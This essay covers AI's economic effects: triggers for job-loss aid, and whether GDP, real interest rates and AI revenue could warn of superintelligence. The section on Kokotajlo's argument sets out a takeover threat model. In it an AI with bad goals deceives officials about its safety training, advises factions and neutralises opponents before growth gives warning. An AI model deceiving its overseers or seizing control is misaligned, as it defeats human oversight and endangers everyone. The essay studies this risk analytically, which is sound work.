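Greenspan's success is a good reason for central banks to interview firms, but not a reason to cut rates now. Daly notes that deregulation, globalisation and stable food and energy prices also helped in the 1990s, whereas energy prices have jumped in 2026. Interviews with firms are also less encouraging today, since few firms report gains that transform their business. In Daly's example, a lender that uses AI to check loan documents is like a factory that replaced its steam engine with an electric motor but kept the same layout.

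### What economists and the public would do about jobs

Karger and colleagues' survey also covered labour policy. Respondents estimated how each of six policies would change GDP and labour force participation, both under their general expectations and if AI progress is rapid, and said whether they supported it. Among economists, 71.8% favour retraining for workers affected by AI, 37.4% a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) and 13.7% a job guarantee. The public supports both targeted programmes and broad ones, including the job guarantee and the basic income.

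Different expectations of AI can't explain much of this gap, because the public gave the rapid scenario a probability of 18% and economists gave it 14%. The two groups more likely disagree about what the policies would do or what they are for. An economist who expects AI to have modest effects will care that a basic income costs a great deal even if few people lose their jobs. Someone worried about their own job may value the guaranteed income more than the average outcome.

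Some evidence supports economists' preference for retraining. Karger and colleagues cite a 2024 study of Trade Adjustment Assistance, a US programme for workers who lose their jobs to foreign competition. Hyman, Kovak and Leive found that the programme shortened unemployment by an average of 1.26 quarters, or nearly four months, and raised participants' total earnings by over $18,000. These results may not carry over to AI. Imports mostly affected jobs at particular factories, whereas AI may keep improving at the jobs that people retrain for. The programme also served people who had lost jobs, but the clearest signs of AI's effect so far concern beginners who were never hired.

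The best policy also depends on how quickly AI changes the economy. Karger and colleagues point out that slow, uneven adoption favours targeted programmes, while rapid automation across the economy might require new taxes and redistribution on a scale no country has tried in peacetime.

### Act now, wait for proof or agree a trigger

A labour ministry can pay for help now, wait for conclusive evidence, or pass a law now that releases the help when a chosen statistic crosses a threshold. Suppose a support programme costs $10 billion and would prevent $40 billion of harm if AI displaced many workers and the help were ready when layoffs started. If there were no large job losses, the $10 billion would be wasted.

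A ministry that waits for proof acts so late that it prevents only $10 billion of harm, so it just breaks even. A trigger detects 80% of real waves of job losses soon enough to prevent $30 billion of harm, and has a 10% chance of going off when there are none. If *p* is the chance of large job losses, the expected net benefits in billions of dollars are

$$\text{act now} = 40p - 10$$
$$\text{trigger} = 0.8p(30 - 10) - 0.1(1-p) \times 10 = 17p - 1$$

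| Chance of large job losses | Act now | Wait for proof | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −8.0 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 15% | −4.0 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 40% | 6.0 | 0 | 5.8 |
| 60% | 14.0 | 0 | 9.2 |

With these numbers, waiting is best if the probability is below about 6%, acting now is best if it is above 39%, and a trigger is best in between. The 14% chance that the economists give to rapid AI progress would favour a trigger, while someone who expects mass layoffs should want the programme straight away. Whatever the probability, the ministry can prepare at little cost, for example by testing retraining courses on a few hundred people and writing the eligibility rules.

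Triggers can also win support from legislators who disagree about whether AI will eliminate jobs. Those who doubt it can vote for a trigger because the government spends nothing on it if they are right, and those who expect heavy losses get aid that doesn't depend on Congress reaching agreement during a crisis.

### Designing a trigger

The simplest trigger for help compares national unemployment with the official baseline. CBO's January projections put unemployment at 4.5% at the end of 2027 and 4.4% at the end of 2028. If help began half a percentage point above the baseline, the thresholds would be 5.0% and 4.9%. Half a percentage point of the US labour force is about 850,000 people, so AI could put hundreds of thousands out of work without triggering help. Any ordinary recession would also trigger it, whether or not AI was the cause.

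The law also has to lock in the baseline forecast on the day it passes. If CBO later raised its unemployment forecast because of AI, a threshold that followed the forecast would rise just as people needed help. The baseline for labour force participation has to fall over time because the population is ageing. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) already projects a decline from 62.5%, so a fixed threshold would eventually be crossed even without AI.

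A trigger based on the gap in unemployment between workers from AI-exposed occupations and other workers is more sensitive to AI and less sensitive to recessions than one based on the overall unemployment rate. The Current Population Survey records the last occupation of unemployed people who have worked before, so statisticians could calculate the unemployment rate for people from the most exposed 40% of occupations, subtract the rate for everyone else who has worked, and publish the gap every quarter. The law would fix the list of exposed occupations, which would be checked against several exposure scores. Longer unemployment benefits and paid retraining would begin once the gap had been at least 0.6 percentage points above its 2026 average for two quarters in a row.

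How well the trigger works depends on random error in the survey. The table assumes the error in each quarter's gap has a standard deviation of 0.3 points and is independent of the previous quarter's. A labour ministry could replace 0.3 with an estimate from past surveys. The false-alarm column gives the chance that the trigger goes off at least once in four years when the true gap hasn't changed. A miss means the trigger still hasn't gone off a year after a lasting rise in the gap.

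| Rule | False alarm within four years | Missed after a year, gap up 1 point | Missed after a year, gap up half a point | Average delay, gap up 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 points, one quarter | 31% | Under 0.1% | 16% | 3 months |
| 0.6 points, two quarters running | 1% | 2% | 69% | 7 months |
| 0.4 points, two quarters running | 11% | 0.2% | 31% | 6 months |

Requiring confirmation in a second quarter almost eliminates false alarms but delays detection by about four months, and a moderate rise will usually go undetected for at least a year. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 points is a reasonable compromise if the help is fairly cheap, because a false alarm then costs little. An expensive programme, such as a basic income, would need the stricter rule. Actual delays would be longer because job losses build up over several quarters and agencies need time to enrol people.

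Like survey error, a collapse of the AI boom could cause a false alarm. Programmers and data-centre engineers would lose their jobs, and the gap would widen because AI had disappointed. This hardly matters for unemployment benefits, since the people affected need support either way, but it would matter a great deal for a tax on AI. A law therefore shouldn't tie every policy to the same trigger.

The gap's worst weakness is that it leaves out beginners. Graduates who can't find a first job have no previous occupation, and people who give up looking don't count as unemployed. The trigger could therefore miss the group for which there is most evidence of harm. A second statistic, such as the share of 20- to 24-year-olds with a job, would cover them, but it would also fall when young people stay in education longer or the economy has an ordinary downturn. If each statistic had an 11% chance of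 a false alarm and the errors were independent, there would be a 21% chance of at least one false alarm.

A trigger also needs a rule for ending the programme, or temporary help becomes permanent. The law could end the extra help when the gap has been less than 0.2 points above its starting point for two quarters, and require a new vote after three years. Using a lower threshold for ending the help than for starting it prevents the programme from stopping and starting every few months.

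### Laws to measure AI's effect on jobs

Most laws and bills so far to measure AI's effect on jobs rely on employers to explain their own layoffs. Since 2025, New York State has asked firms to say on their mass-layoff notices whether automation was a reason. In November 2025, U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would require large companies and federal agencies to report regularly to the Labor Department on AI-related layoffs and hiring, and on jobs left unfilled because of AI.

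Asking firms about positions left unfilled is an improvement, because layoff notices do not capture reduced hiring. But firms' own explanations are a poor basis for triggering policy. A firm may blame AI because that looks better to investors than admitting to weak sales, or leave AI out to avoid bad publicity. It would have even more reason to distort its answer if that answer could lead to a new tax or obligation.

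Official surveys avoid this problem because they ask workers whether they have a job, not why they lost it. Members of both parties have proposed an AI Data Act to improve federal statistics on the digital economy, according to 虎嗅网. Luck's critique recommends better statistics as the cheapest protection against a budget mistake worth trillions.

Quadrupling the survey sample would halve the random error to 0.15 points. The trigger's threshold could then fall from 0.6 to 0.3 points with the same 1% chance of a false alarm, and the chance of missing a half-point rise for a year would drop from 69% to 2%.

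## What economic data can and cannot say about when superintelligence will come

Some AI safety researchers hope economic data could warn governments about superintelligence, much as a trigger would warn a labour ministry about job losses. In this scenario, growth would speed up sharply while people still controlled AI, giving governments years to prepare. This works only if AI transforms the economy before it becomes powerful enough to escape control.

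### Measuring takeoff by world output

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed measuring its speed by world output. In a slow takeoff, output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. The four-year doubling requires annual growth of

$$2^{1/4} - 1 \approx 18.9\%$$

so even a "slow" takeoff means growth about six times as fast as the 3% or so that the world economy usually manages.

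If growth accelerated smoothly, governments would have plenty of notice from the data. For example, a growth rate that started at 2.5% and was multiplied by 1.5 each year would pass 8% in the third year, reach 19% in the fifth and exceed 100% in the tenth. Governments would have about seven years between the first clearly abnormal figure and the first year in which the economy doubled.

Some people argue that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, must be more than five years away, because otherwise AI would already be adding noticeably to growth.

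### Why AI could take control before growth speeds up

*Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (Kokotajlo, 2020) criticizes that inference, among other things. Its argument has four steps.

1. What matters for safety is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to prevent an AI catastrophe. It could come years before the catastrophe itself.
2. Growth speeds up because AI has gained certain abilities, and only after firms have had time to build products and factories around them.
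3. Loss of control would also follow from certain AI abilities, after a delay of its own.
4. The two sets of abilities may arrive at different times and the two delays may differ, so nothing guarantees that growth will speed up first.

If *c* is the date when the relevant abilities arrive and *d* is the delay that follows, the warning that growth data give is

$$W = (c_{\text{control}} + d_{\text{control}}) - (c_{\text{growth}} + d_{\text{growth}})$$

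Suppose AI that could transform the economy arrives in 2031 but takes seven years to spread, while AI that could seize power arrives in 2034 and takes two years to do so. Growth would then speed up in 2038, two years after the point of no return, even though the economically useful AI came first.

Kokotajlo gives several reasons why *W* might be negative. An AI that replaces millions of workers has to cost less than their wages, but one that advises a political faction could be worth a million dollars a day. Building factories and displacing established firms takes years, whereas Cortés conquered Mexico in two. An AI with bad goals might only need to convince officials that the safety method used to train it had worked, which some respected people would probably already be saying. Governments might also keep their best AI secret and off the market.

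He also describes a future that meets Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff but gives no economic warning. A government pools the country's computing power and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI is too expensive to transform the economy but clever enough to neutralise its opponents. World output later doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year, but by then people have already lost control.

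Kokotajlo doesn't claim that control will be lost first, only that growth is a noisy guide to when it will happen.

### Objections to Kokotajlo

Kokotajlo's historical evidence drew the most damaging objection. He had pointed out that Europeans dominated the world's oceans by 1700, although world growth took off only around 1850. A commenter replied that growth had sped up earlier in Britain, where population, a rough stand-in for output at the time, grew 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 and 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700, about twice the world rate. Kokotajlo agreed that output in the most advanced country is a better measure than world output, and that the Industrial Revolution supports his case less than he had thought. For AI, this means watching output in the United States and China.

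Another objection is that AI has many more ways to be useful than to take over, so some extra growth should come first. Kokotajlo answered that AI might have to automate about 30% of human tasks to speed up growth, and that by then it could probably do enough to take control. His answer assumes that the dangerous abilities come within that first 30%, and nobody knows whether they do. But AI has already proved famous theorems while failing at ordinary office work, so its abilities don't arrive in order of economic value.

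Regulation could further weaken the link between AI capabilities and economic growth. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* describes a world where governments keep AI out of housing and medicine, so very strong AI tools could exist for years without making people much richer. Its outlook is more hopeful than Kokotajlo's, because the same rules probably wouldn't stop researchers from using those tools to make AI safer.

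### The race between diffusion and capability

In *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and thinks there is an even chance of it by 2034. He then estimates how long several later developments would take.

| Time from AGI until | 25% chance it is less than | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs | 3 years | 10 years | No estimate |
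| AI is clearly smarter than the top geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
| People could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them | 3 years | 10 years | 50 years |

Alexander concludes that in most futures, superhuman AI arrives before human-level AI has finished spreading. This would happen about 64% of the time if the first two gaps were independent and each followed a log-normal distribution (a bell curve on a scale of ratios) fitted to his figures.

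For diffusion to win the race, at least one of three things would have to happen:

- AI improves quickly up to expert level and then slows down. People have produced plenty of training data at their own level and none above it, and Alexander expects a worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028.
- AI spreads much faster than earlier technologies. Personal computers took about 20 years to go from invaluable to standard in most jobs, partly because firms had to hire people to run them. An AI that could connect itself to a firm's systems and train the staff would remove much of that delay.
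- Superhuman AI needs more chips, electricity and data than today's economy can supply, so the economy has to grow first.

Ege Erdil, lead author of the GATE model, expects the last of these. In 2025 he gave only about a 10% chance that, in the following decade, algorithms would improve ten times as fast for several months without much more computing power. He thinks AI research can't speed up dramatically until AI has automated much of the economy, which would certainly show up in statistics. The value of economic data as a warning therefore depends largely on whether AI could improve itself inside a few data centres.

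Loss of control may also come later than superhuman AI. Alexander's median gap to the point of no return is ten years, the same as his diffusion gap, because he thinks AI would probably have to be widespread as well as brilliant to take over. In his most likely scenario, AGI arrives in 2031, AI does more than half of jobs by the late 2030s, and growth explodes at about the same time as people lose the ability to stop AI. GDP would then provide almost no warning, but the share of work done by AI would have been rising for years.

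### Nordhaus's tests

Economic indicators could in principle reveal an approaching takeoff before output doubles within a four-year period. In 2021, the economist William Nordhaus proposed tests for an economic singularity, a point at which growth accelerates without limit. According to Cunningham, the main signs would be a rising growth rate and a rising share of income going to capital, the owners of machines, buildings and software. Nordhaus found little evidence of either.

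Capital's share matters because machines help produce more machines. Suppose better technology raises output by 1%. Part of the extra output becomes new equipment, which raises output again by α%, where α is capital's share of income. That pays for more equipment, and so on. With a constant number of workers, the total in a standard growth model is

$$g = g_A(1 + \alpha + \alpha^2 + \dots) = \frac{g_A}{1-\alpha}$$

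where *g_A* is the growth of technology. If technology improves 1% a year, output grows 1.7% a year when capital's share is 40%, 5% when it is 80%, and 20% when it is 95%. Growth becomes explosive as the need for human workers disappears, even if technology improves no faster.

Neither workers' share of US GDP nor GDP growth looks unusual now. Workers received about 60% of GDP when Erdil made his estimates, and he calculated that full automation would be a century or more away if the trend in their share continued. GDP grew at an annualised rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to *US-Staatsanleihen* (2026), an article on the German investment site aktiencheck.de. That is strong growth, but spending on data centres can raise growth for a few years without AI doing anyone's job.

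To judge such figures, *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the US think tank FAI, fits a simple statistical model to quarterly US growth since late 2020 and calculates the range that should contain 99% of the results for 2026 and 2027. One quarter of 10% growth would fall far outside the range, but a quarter of 5% would not. The test isn't very sensitive, because the data start during the recovery from the pandemic, when growth was erratic. Even a 10% quarter would need checking, since economies also rebound quickly after wars and financial crises.

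Capital's share of income can also mislead. While chips are scarce, chipmakers earn very high profits, which increase capital's share even if AI replaces no workers. Official growth figures, by contrast, could understate a real acceleration, because GDP gives little weight to goods that become very cheap.

Forecasts of faster growth have a poor record too. The inventor Ray Kurzweil argued in 2001 that technology would let the US economy grow faster than 3.5% a year. FAI finds that between 2002 and 2024 growth exceeded that rate only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, after the pandemic recession. Elon Musk predicted double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months in a forecast that FAI quoted in January 2026, so the forecast period ends in about the middle of 2027.

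### What interest rates should do

Bond prices reflect what investors expect decades ahead, so they could give earlier warning than GDP. Someone who expects to be much richer in 2040 has less reason to save today. If many people think this way, borrowers have to offer higher interest to attract savings. Economists summarise this in the Ramsey rule:

$$r = \rho + \sigma g$$

Here *r* is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), ρ is how impatient people are, *g* is how fast they expect their consumption to grow, and σ is how quickly an extra dollar loses value to them as they get richer. With σ = 1, someone who becomes twice as rich cares half as much about an extra dollar. If σ = 1 and ρ is 1%, expected growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and expected growth of 10% gives 11%.

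Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) point out in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that fear of extinction also raises real interest rates. People who think everyone may die have less reason to save, so a 2% annual risk of extinction adds about two percentage points to the rate. Share prices are harder to interpret, because rapid growth could raise them while extinction would make shares worthless.

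The evidence comes from bonds whose payments rise with inflation in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, and from surveys of expected inflation in 89 countries. Higher real interest rates tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. But the forecast periods overlap, so the data contain far fewer independent cases than the charts appear to show.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish originally argued that low 30- to 50-year real rates meant either that transformative AI was decades away or that the market was badly wrong. This is persuasive against the view that everyone expects explosive growth soon, but much weaker against the view that investors give it a moderate chance. For example, suppose growth stays at 2% for 15 years, and investors think it might then jump to 10% for the next 15. The table shows the 30-year real rate for different probabilities of the jump.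 It uses the Ramsey rule with ρ = 1% and σ = 1 and averages the bond's value across the two outcomes.

| Chance of the jump | 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.2% |
| 20% | 3.5% |
| 50% | 4.4% |
| 100% | 7.0% |

A one-in-five chance of the largest economic change since the Industrial Revolution would raise real interest rates by only half a point. That is easy to miss, because real rates have risen several points since the pandemic for other reasons. The simple rule linking real rates to expected consumption growth also can't explain why they were well below zero in 2020, when almost nobody expected consumption to shrink for decades.

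Basil Halperin accepts much of this. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), he describes the argument as a gut check that rules out growth of 30%, or even 10%, in the near future. He says growth of 5% would be hard to infer from interest rates.

### Why real rates are high now

Real rates have climbed since that interview. The 30-year rate was 2.75% when Halperin spoke on 31 March 2026 and 3.19% on 23 November, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026), another aktiencheck.de article. EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026) gives the 10-year rate for 2 December as 2.91%. A November auction of 10-year inflation-protected bonds had the highest real rate since 2002. But the 10-year rate reached 4.41% in January 2000, at the height of the dot-com boom, so high real rates don't necessarily mean that a singularity is near.

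Higher expectations for AI are only one possible reason for the rise in 10-year rates. Chinn's *Is It Real?* (2026) shows that most of the increase between late February and September was in real rates, not expected inflation. The increase began with the war on Iran. Bloomberg's *US 10-Year Yield Set for Historic Run Above 5% on Fed Cycle* (2026) also lists persistent inflation, expected rate rises by the Federal Reserve, the federal deficit and heavy borrowing by AI companies.

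The borrowing is the hardest of these to separate from expectations about AI. The rating agency Fitch, cited in a December *US-Staatsanleihen* article, estimates that financially sound US companies outside the financial sector sold about $940 billion of bonds in the first ten months of 2026, a third more than a year earlier. Firms that borrow to build data centres push rates up directly, whether or not their investment pays off. A rise in rates caused by AI debt could therefore be mistaken for a sign that investors expect a takeoff.

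Direct tests suggest that AI does not explain the rise in the natural rate of interest, which has been about a percentage point since 2020. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) added up the rate's changes in the three-day windows around releases of major AI models. If news about AI had caused the rise, much of it should have occurred in those windows, but the rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points in them. News about government borrowing explained about a fifth of the rise and news about monetary policy none of it. Christensen and Rudebusch call the rest a puzzle.

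*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined long-term bond yields around the dates of 30 AI releases by four companies between November 2022 and December 2025. At some maturities, yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected AGI sooner.

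By the Ramsey rule, faster expected growth or a higher risk of extinction should raise interest rates, so a fall in rates after AI news might mean investors concluded that AI would add less to growth or was less likely to kill everyone. Other explanations fit a fall equally well. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* suggests that faster growth would make US government debt safer, because tax revenue rises slightly faster than GDP, and investors would then accept a lower yield. AI might also increase the incomes of wealthy households, which save a lot and buy bonds.

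Theory doesn't settle whether transformative AI would raise or lower interest rates. In one model by Maresca (2025), the belief that it is coming raises rates well before any breakthrough, because households compete to accumulate wealth. In another, people who depend on wages and can't buy risky assets save heavily, and the safe rate falls to about zero while the economy grows 11% a year. Blockworks reports that the first model gave rates of 16% and that Maresca regards the two results as the range of possibilities.

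Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that the effect of expected growth on saving depends on the kind of growth. People who expect more of the same goods can save less, but people who expect a treatment in 2040 that adds decades of healthy life have good reason to save more.

The Minneapolis Fed gives another reason rates might respond weakly. In the Ramsey rule, rates depend on consumption growth, and technology makes up about 15% of US output but only 7% of consumption. A boom in data centres can therefore raise GDP growth without making households feel much richer.

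A 30-year real rate near 3% is good evidence that most investors don't confidently expect explosive growth within a decade or two. We can learn little from it about whether they put the chance at 5% or 20%, or whether they are right.

### Extrapolating AI revenue

Kokotajlo thought the value of AI companies would be a better guide than GDP, and Erdil used a related measure, the revenue of the chipmaker Nvidia. Erdil first estimated how much AI would earn if it did all remote work. Jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of US wages, or about $7.4 trillion a year. He scaled this to the world economy, allowing for poorer countries having fewer such jobs, and got about $20 trillion.

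Nvidia's revenue would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years if it kept growing at its recent percentage rate, but would take centuries if it kept rising by the same dollar amount each quarter. Erdil expected something in between, because fast growth usually slows as an industry gets larger. Internet companies' revenue, for example, doubled every year in the 1990s but has doubled at most twice since 2000, after inflation. His overall median for full automation of remote work was about 20 years, close to the 2050 median for AGI in the LEAP survey.

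In November 2026 Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the latest quarter, double the figure of a year earlier, according to Xinhua. That is $463 billion at an annual rate, which has to double about 5.4 times to reach $20 trillion, so the date it gets there depends almost entirely on how quickly growth slows.

| Assumption about Nvidia's revenue | Years to $20 trillion | Date |
|---|---|---|
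| Keeps doubling every year | 5.4 | 2032 |
| Growth rate falls 15% with each doubling | 9.5 | 2036 |
| Growth rate falls 30% with each doubling | 20 | 2047 |
| Rises by the past year's dollar amount every year | 83 | 2110 |

Erdil thought a 30% slowdown per doubling was the most plausible, and on that assumption the date is still about two decades away. The steady-doubling forecast is still 2032 or 2033, as it was in 2025. Annualized revenue has risen by about $59 billion a quarter over the past year, three times the $20 billion that Erdil calculated in 2025, so the slowest projection already looks wrong.

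Nvidia's revenue measures what companies spend on AI, not what AI produces. Much of that spending is a bet on future demand, partly funded by borrowing, and could collapse if the demand doesn't appear. Rapid revenue growth at AI companies is only slightly better evidence about when superintelligence will come. Halperin notes that Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold in 2025 and thinks such growth could continue for years in a boom like that of the late 1990s, without an explosion in GDP.

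The $20 trillion threshold could also be far too high, because it is based on firms paying as much for AI as they now pay their staff. If competition pushed the price down to a tenth of the wage, AI could do all remote work with $2 trillion of revenue, and Nvidia's revenue would reach that level in about two years of steady doubling. This example shows that revenue is a poor measure of how much work AI can do. It isn't a forecast, because AI still can't do most remote jobs at any price.

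A more useful figure is the revenue that AI earns per chip, which Erdil estimated at about $10,000 a year for each of Nvidia's leading chips. He found that it had stayed roughly constant since ChatGPT appeared, even though models had become much better. AI companies had earned more mainly by using more chips. If revenue per chip rose while the number of chips grew, that would be evidence that AI was taking over more valuable work.

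### How much an ordinary-looking economy proves

None of these indicators currently shows a takeoff. How much that should reassure anyone depends on whether the indicators would look different if superintelligence were close. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance of superintelligence within five years, and that if it isn't coming, the economy has a 95% chance of looking ordinary today. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

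$$P(\text{soon} \mid \text{ordinary}) = \frac{0.3q}{0.3q + 0.7 \times 0.95}$$

where *q* is the chance that the economy would look ordinary even with superintelligence less than five years away.

| If superintelligence is close, chance the economy still looks ordinary | Updated chance of superintelligence within five years |
|---|---|
| 20% | 8% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 90% | 29% |

Someone who expects growth to speed up years before superintelligence, as in a smooth slow takeoff, should choose a low *q* and treat ordinary data as substantial evidence that superintelligence is not near. Someone convinced by Kokotajlo should choose a high *q*, so the same data should hardly change their mind. The data can't settle which of them is right, because they disagree about what it would look like before superintelligence.

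Ordinary economic data are much better evidence about the economy than about when superintelligence will come. They show that explosive growth hasn't started, and they make it unlikely that AI will transform national output within the next year or two, since AI would first have to spread widely and visibly through firms. A treasury can rely on this evidence for its next budget, but an AI safety agency can't use it to rule out superintelligence inside a laboratory.

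Several quarters of 10% growth outside a recovery, together with a rapidly rising capital share and 30-year real rates of 7%, would be very hard to explain without AI, though the warning might come late.

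## Whether safety and policy work should put near-term economic forecasts first

Economic data are a poor guide to when superintelligence will come, so an AI safety researcher could reasonably leave economic forecasting to economists. A labour ministry could also reasonably leave superintelligence to safety researchers. The dispute is about where additional researchers, grants and civil servants' time would do the most good, since hardly anyone wants to drop either kind of work altogether.

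*Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) attributes part of the disagreement to a tension between certainty and extremity. Some people prefer to work on effects of AI that they already understand, and others on effects that may never happen but would be far worse. The AI researcher Andrew Ng once compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Forecasts cannot settle the part of the disagreement that comes from values. Someone who thinks society should help its worst-off members first, for example, would probably work on fairness whatever the odds of a catastrophe.

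### Forecasts that come due

Forecasters can check near-term economic forecasts soon enough to learn from them. A forecast of labour force participation for 2027 can be checked in early 2028, whereas someone who predicts AGI in 2050 may have retired by then. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda for the field, argues that timelines are also less valuable because they predict vague notions such as human-level machine intelligence. It recommends expert surveys more for short- and medium-term questions than for long-term ones.

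The philosopher Toby Ord gives the best answer in the discussion of his essay *Broad timelines* (2026). He wants to know by what date people must have solved alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. When AI could replace people in 99% of fully remote jobs is a more precise question, but it doesn't answer his. Forecasters would still have to work out how the two dates relate, and they would get stuck on the last 1% of jobs, some of which people might keep for legal reasons.

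Ord is right that being easy to check doesn't make a quantity worth forecasting. Forecasters also learn more slowly than proponents of near-term forecasting suggest, because a five-year growth forecast yields only one result. Frequent feedback about AI itself comes mostly from forecasts of its adoption and test scores, which matter less to a ministry than growth does.

### Decisions that governments have to make anyway

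A government has to pass next year's budget whether superintelligence is three years away or thirty. The online forum question *Why does AGI occur almost nowhere, not even just as a remark* asks why academics and institutions that plan for 2050 or 2070 hardly mention AGI. One possible explanation given there is that plans for a fast takeoff are useless, so it makes sense to assume longer timelines.

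A ministry setting a retraining budget can reasonably assume that superintelligence won't transform the economy in the next few years. If it does so in 2029, the number of college places funded for 2030 will hardly matter, so the ministry may as well plan for the futures in which that number matters. But the same assumption would lead planners to undervalue measures that could change how a fast takeoff goes, such as letting officials inspect a company's most capable models before release.

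Somebody has to produce economic forecasts in time for policy deadlines, and Treasury economists already do. The deadlines alone don't mean that AI safety researchers should join them.

### Institutions that might still help later

Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, argued in *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated* (2022) that work on today's AI may leave behind institutions that help with more powerful systems. Carefully assessing the risks of current systems prevents some harm now and gives companies and regulators experience they will bring to the next generation of models.

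*Which type of transformative AI will come first?*, an article from the research organisation Forethought, argues that only people living before the first big change AI causes can work on that change, while later changes can also be worked on by people living after it. After the first change, more people will also be paying attention to AI, and AI systems may be doing much of the research.

Institutions take a long time to build, which is a reason to start early. When Ord met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found a field called "AI governance", and Ord didn't know what he meant by the term. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want their help.

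But institutions built for one purpose may be useless for another. According to one reply to Ord's essay, work aimed at short timelines usually transfers well to longer ones, while work aimed at long timelines transfers less well to short ones. For example, a test that reveals whether a model is deceiving its developers would be useful in both 2028 and 2045, whereas a better quarterly survey of laid-off paralegals would be useful only if AI spreads through the economy while people are still in charge.

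The reply gives no evidence for the general claim, but it makes sense to ask whether any proposed institution would transfer. An office that can demand usage data from AI companies would transfer better than a retraining agency, because the same data could show whether companies are handing their own research over to AI.

### Whether a better timeline would change anyone's plans

Brundage mainly criticized research on AGI timelines. He accepted that the early surveys and reports had been valuable, because they showed that AGI this century was a serious possibility, but he thought more precision would change little. Most of the necessary work, such as better risk assessment, coordination between companies, regulation and safety research, was worth doing as quickly as possible on any reasonable timeline. Timelines would matter if the question were whether AGI was one year or a hundred years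 away.

Brundage drew partly on his own experience. Between 2020 and 2022, he and his colleagues at OpenAI were confident that AI would get much better at producing language and images. They were right, but being right didn't help them prepare very much. They still had to study each system for risks, some of which he thinks nobody could have foreseen, and alert people who had ignored the earlier forecasts. Brundage connected this to a dilemma David Collingridge described, in which governments know too little about a technology when it is new and find it hard to change later.

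A simple calculation supports him on precision. Suppose a forecaster's median for AGI is 10 years, with an 80% range of about 3 to 36 years. Moving the median to 12 years and stretching the range in proportion lowers the chance of AGI within five years from 24% to 19%, and within ten years from 50% to 43%. A commenter on *Whether you have a 5-10 year timeline or a 15-20 year timeline* makes the same point and concludes that people should ask which strategies would help if AGI arrived in a given year.

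The strongest objections to Brundage came from people whose work depends on when AGI arrives. One commenter would scale up the best existing safety methods if AGI were five years away, look for new concepts if it were ten, and help build the field if it were twenty. The difference between five and ten years mattered a lot to this person, and the difference between twenty and twenty-five much less. Another pointed out that if the chance of AGI within ten years doubles, it can be worth spending twice as much on a measure that helps only if AGI comes by then. Brundage conceded that funding a preferred AI lab was a good counterexample to his argument.

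His argument makes timeline research look less valuable without making economic forecasts more valuable. Economic forecasts have to pass the same test of whether they could change a decision, and some do. The OBR's AI assumption could affect whether British taxes rise, while the CBO's is too small to change many legislators' votes.

One commenter on Brundage's essay was less interested in the year AGI arrives than in what share of GDP AI companies will account for by then and how big an issue AI will be in politics.

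### AI as normal technology

The fullest case for concentrating on gradual change is Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count even major technologies such as electricity and the internet as normal, and they expect AI to take decades to transform the economy. After researchers invent a method, companies have to build products with it, people have to adopt them, and organisations have to change their routines. Progress at each stage depends partly on lessons from the others.

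Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* discusses a comparison of chess and driving that shows how the need for real-world testing can slow AI development. AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself, needed three hours of training to surpass every human chess player. Self-driving cars have taken more than two decades, because developers have to test them on real roads to get the data for the next version. Benchmarks can also mislead. A tool for predicting sepsis from Epic, a maker of hospital software, looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

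If this is right, governments should make reducing uncertainty a main goal, partly by measuring AI's effects on the economy. They should also invest in resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb harm and recover. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that drastic measures designed for superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. According to a review in Jotwell, a website where legal scholars discuss recent work, the argument doesn't extend to laws on present harms such as labour displacement and deepfakes.

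Their newer work takes rapid progress more seriously. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and want to test whether it can automate AI research. They still think that human and organisational change will set the pace. They criticise both technological determinists, who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle, and people who treat existing institutions as fixed. For example, determinists predict rapid cures for nearly all diseases, and defenders of existing institutions reply that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues would ask how to make the trials faster.

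Economic forecasters could do the same for other industries by identifying the bottlenecks and estimating how long each will last. But even this group does not put economic forecasts first. Its new organisation, STABL, has four research questions, and the first is how to measure progress towards AI that improves itself.

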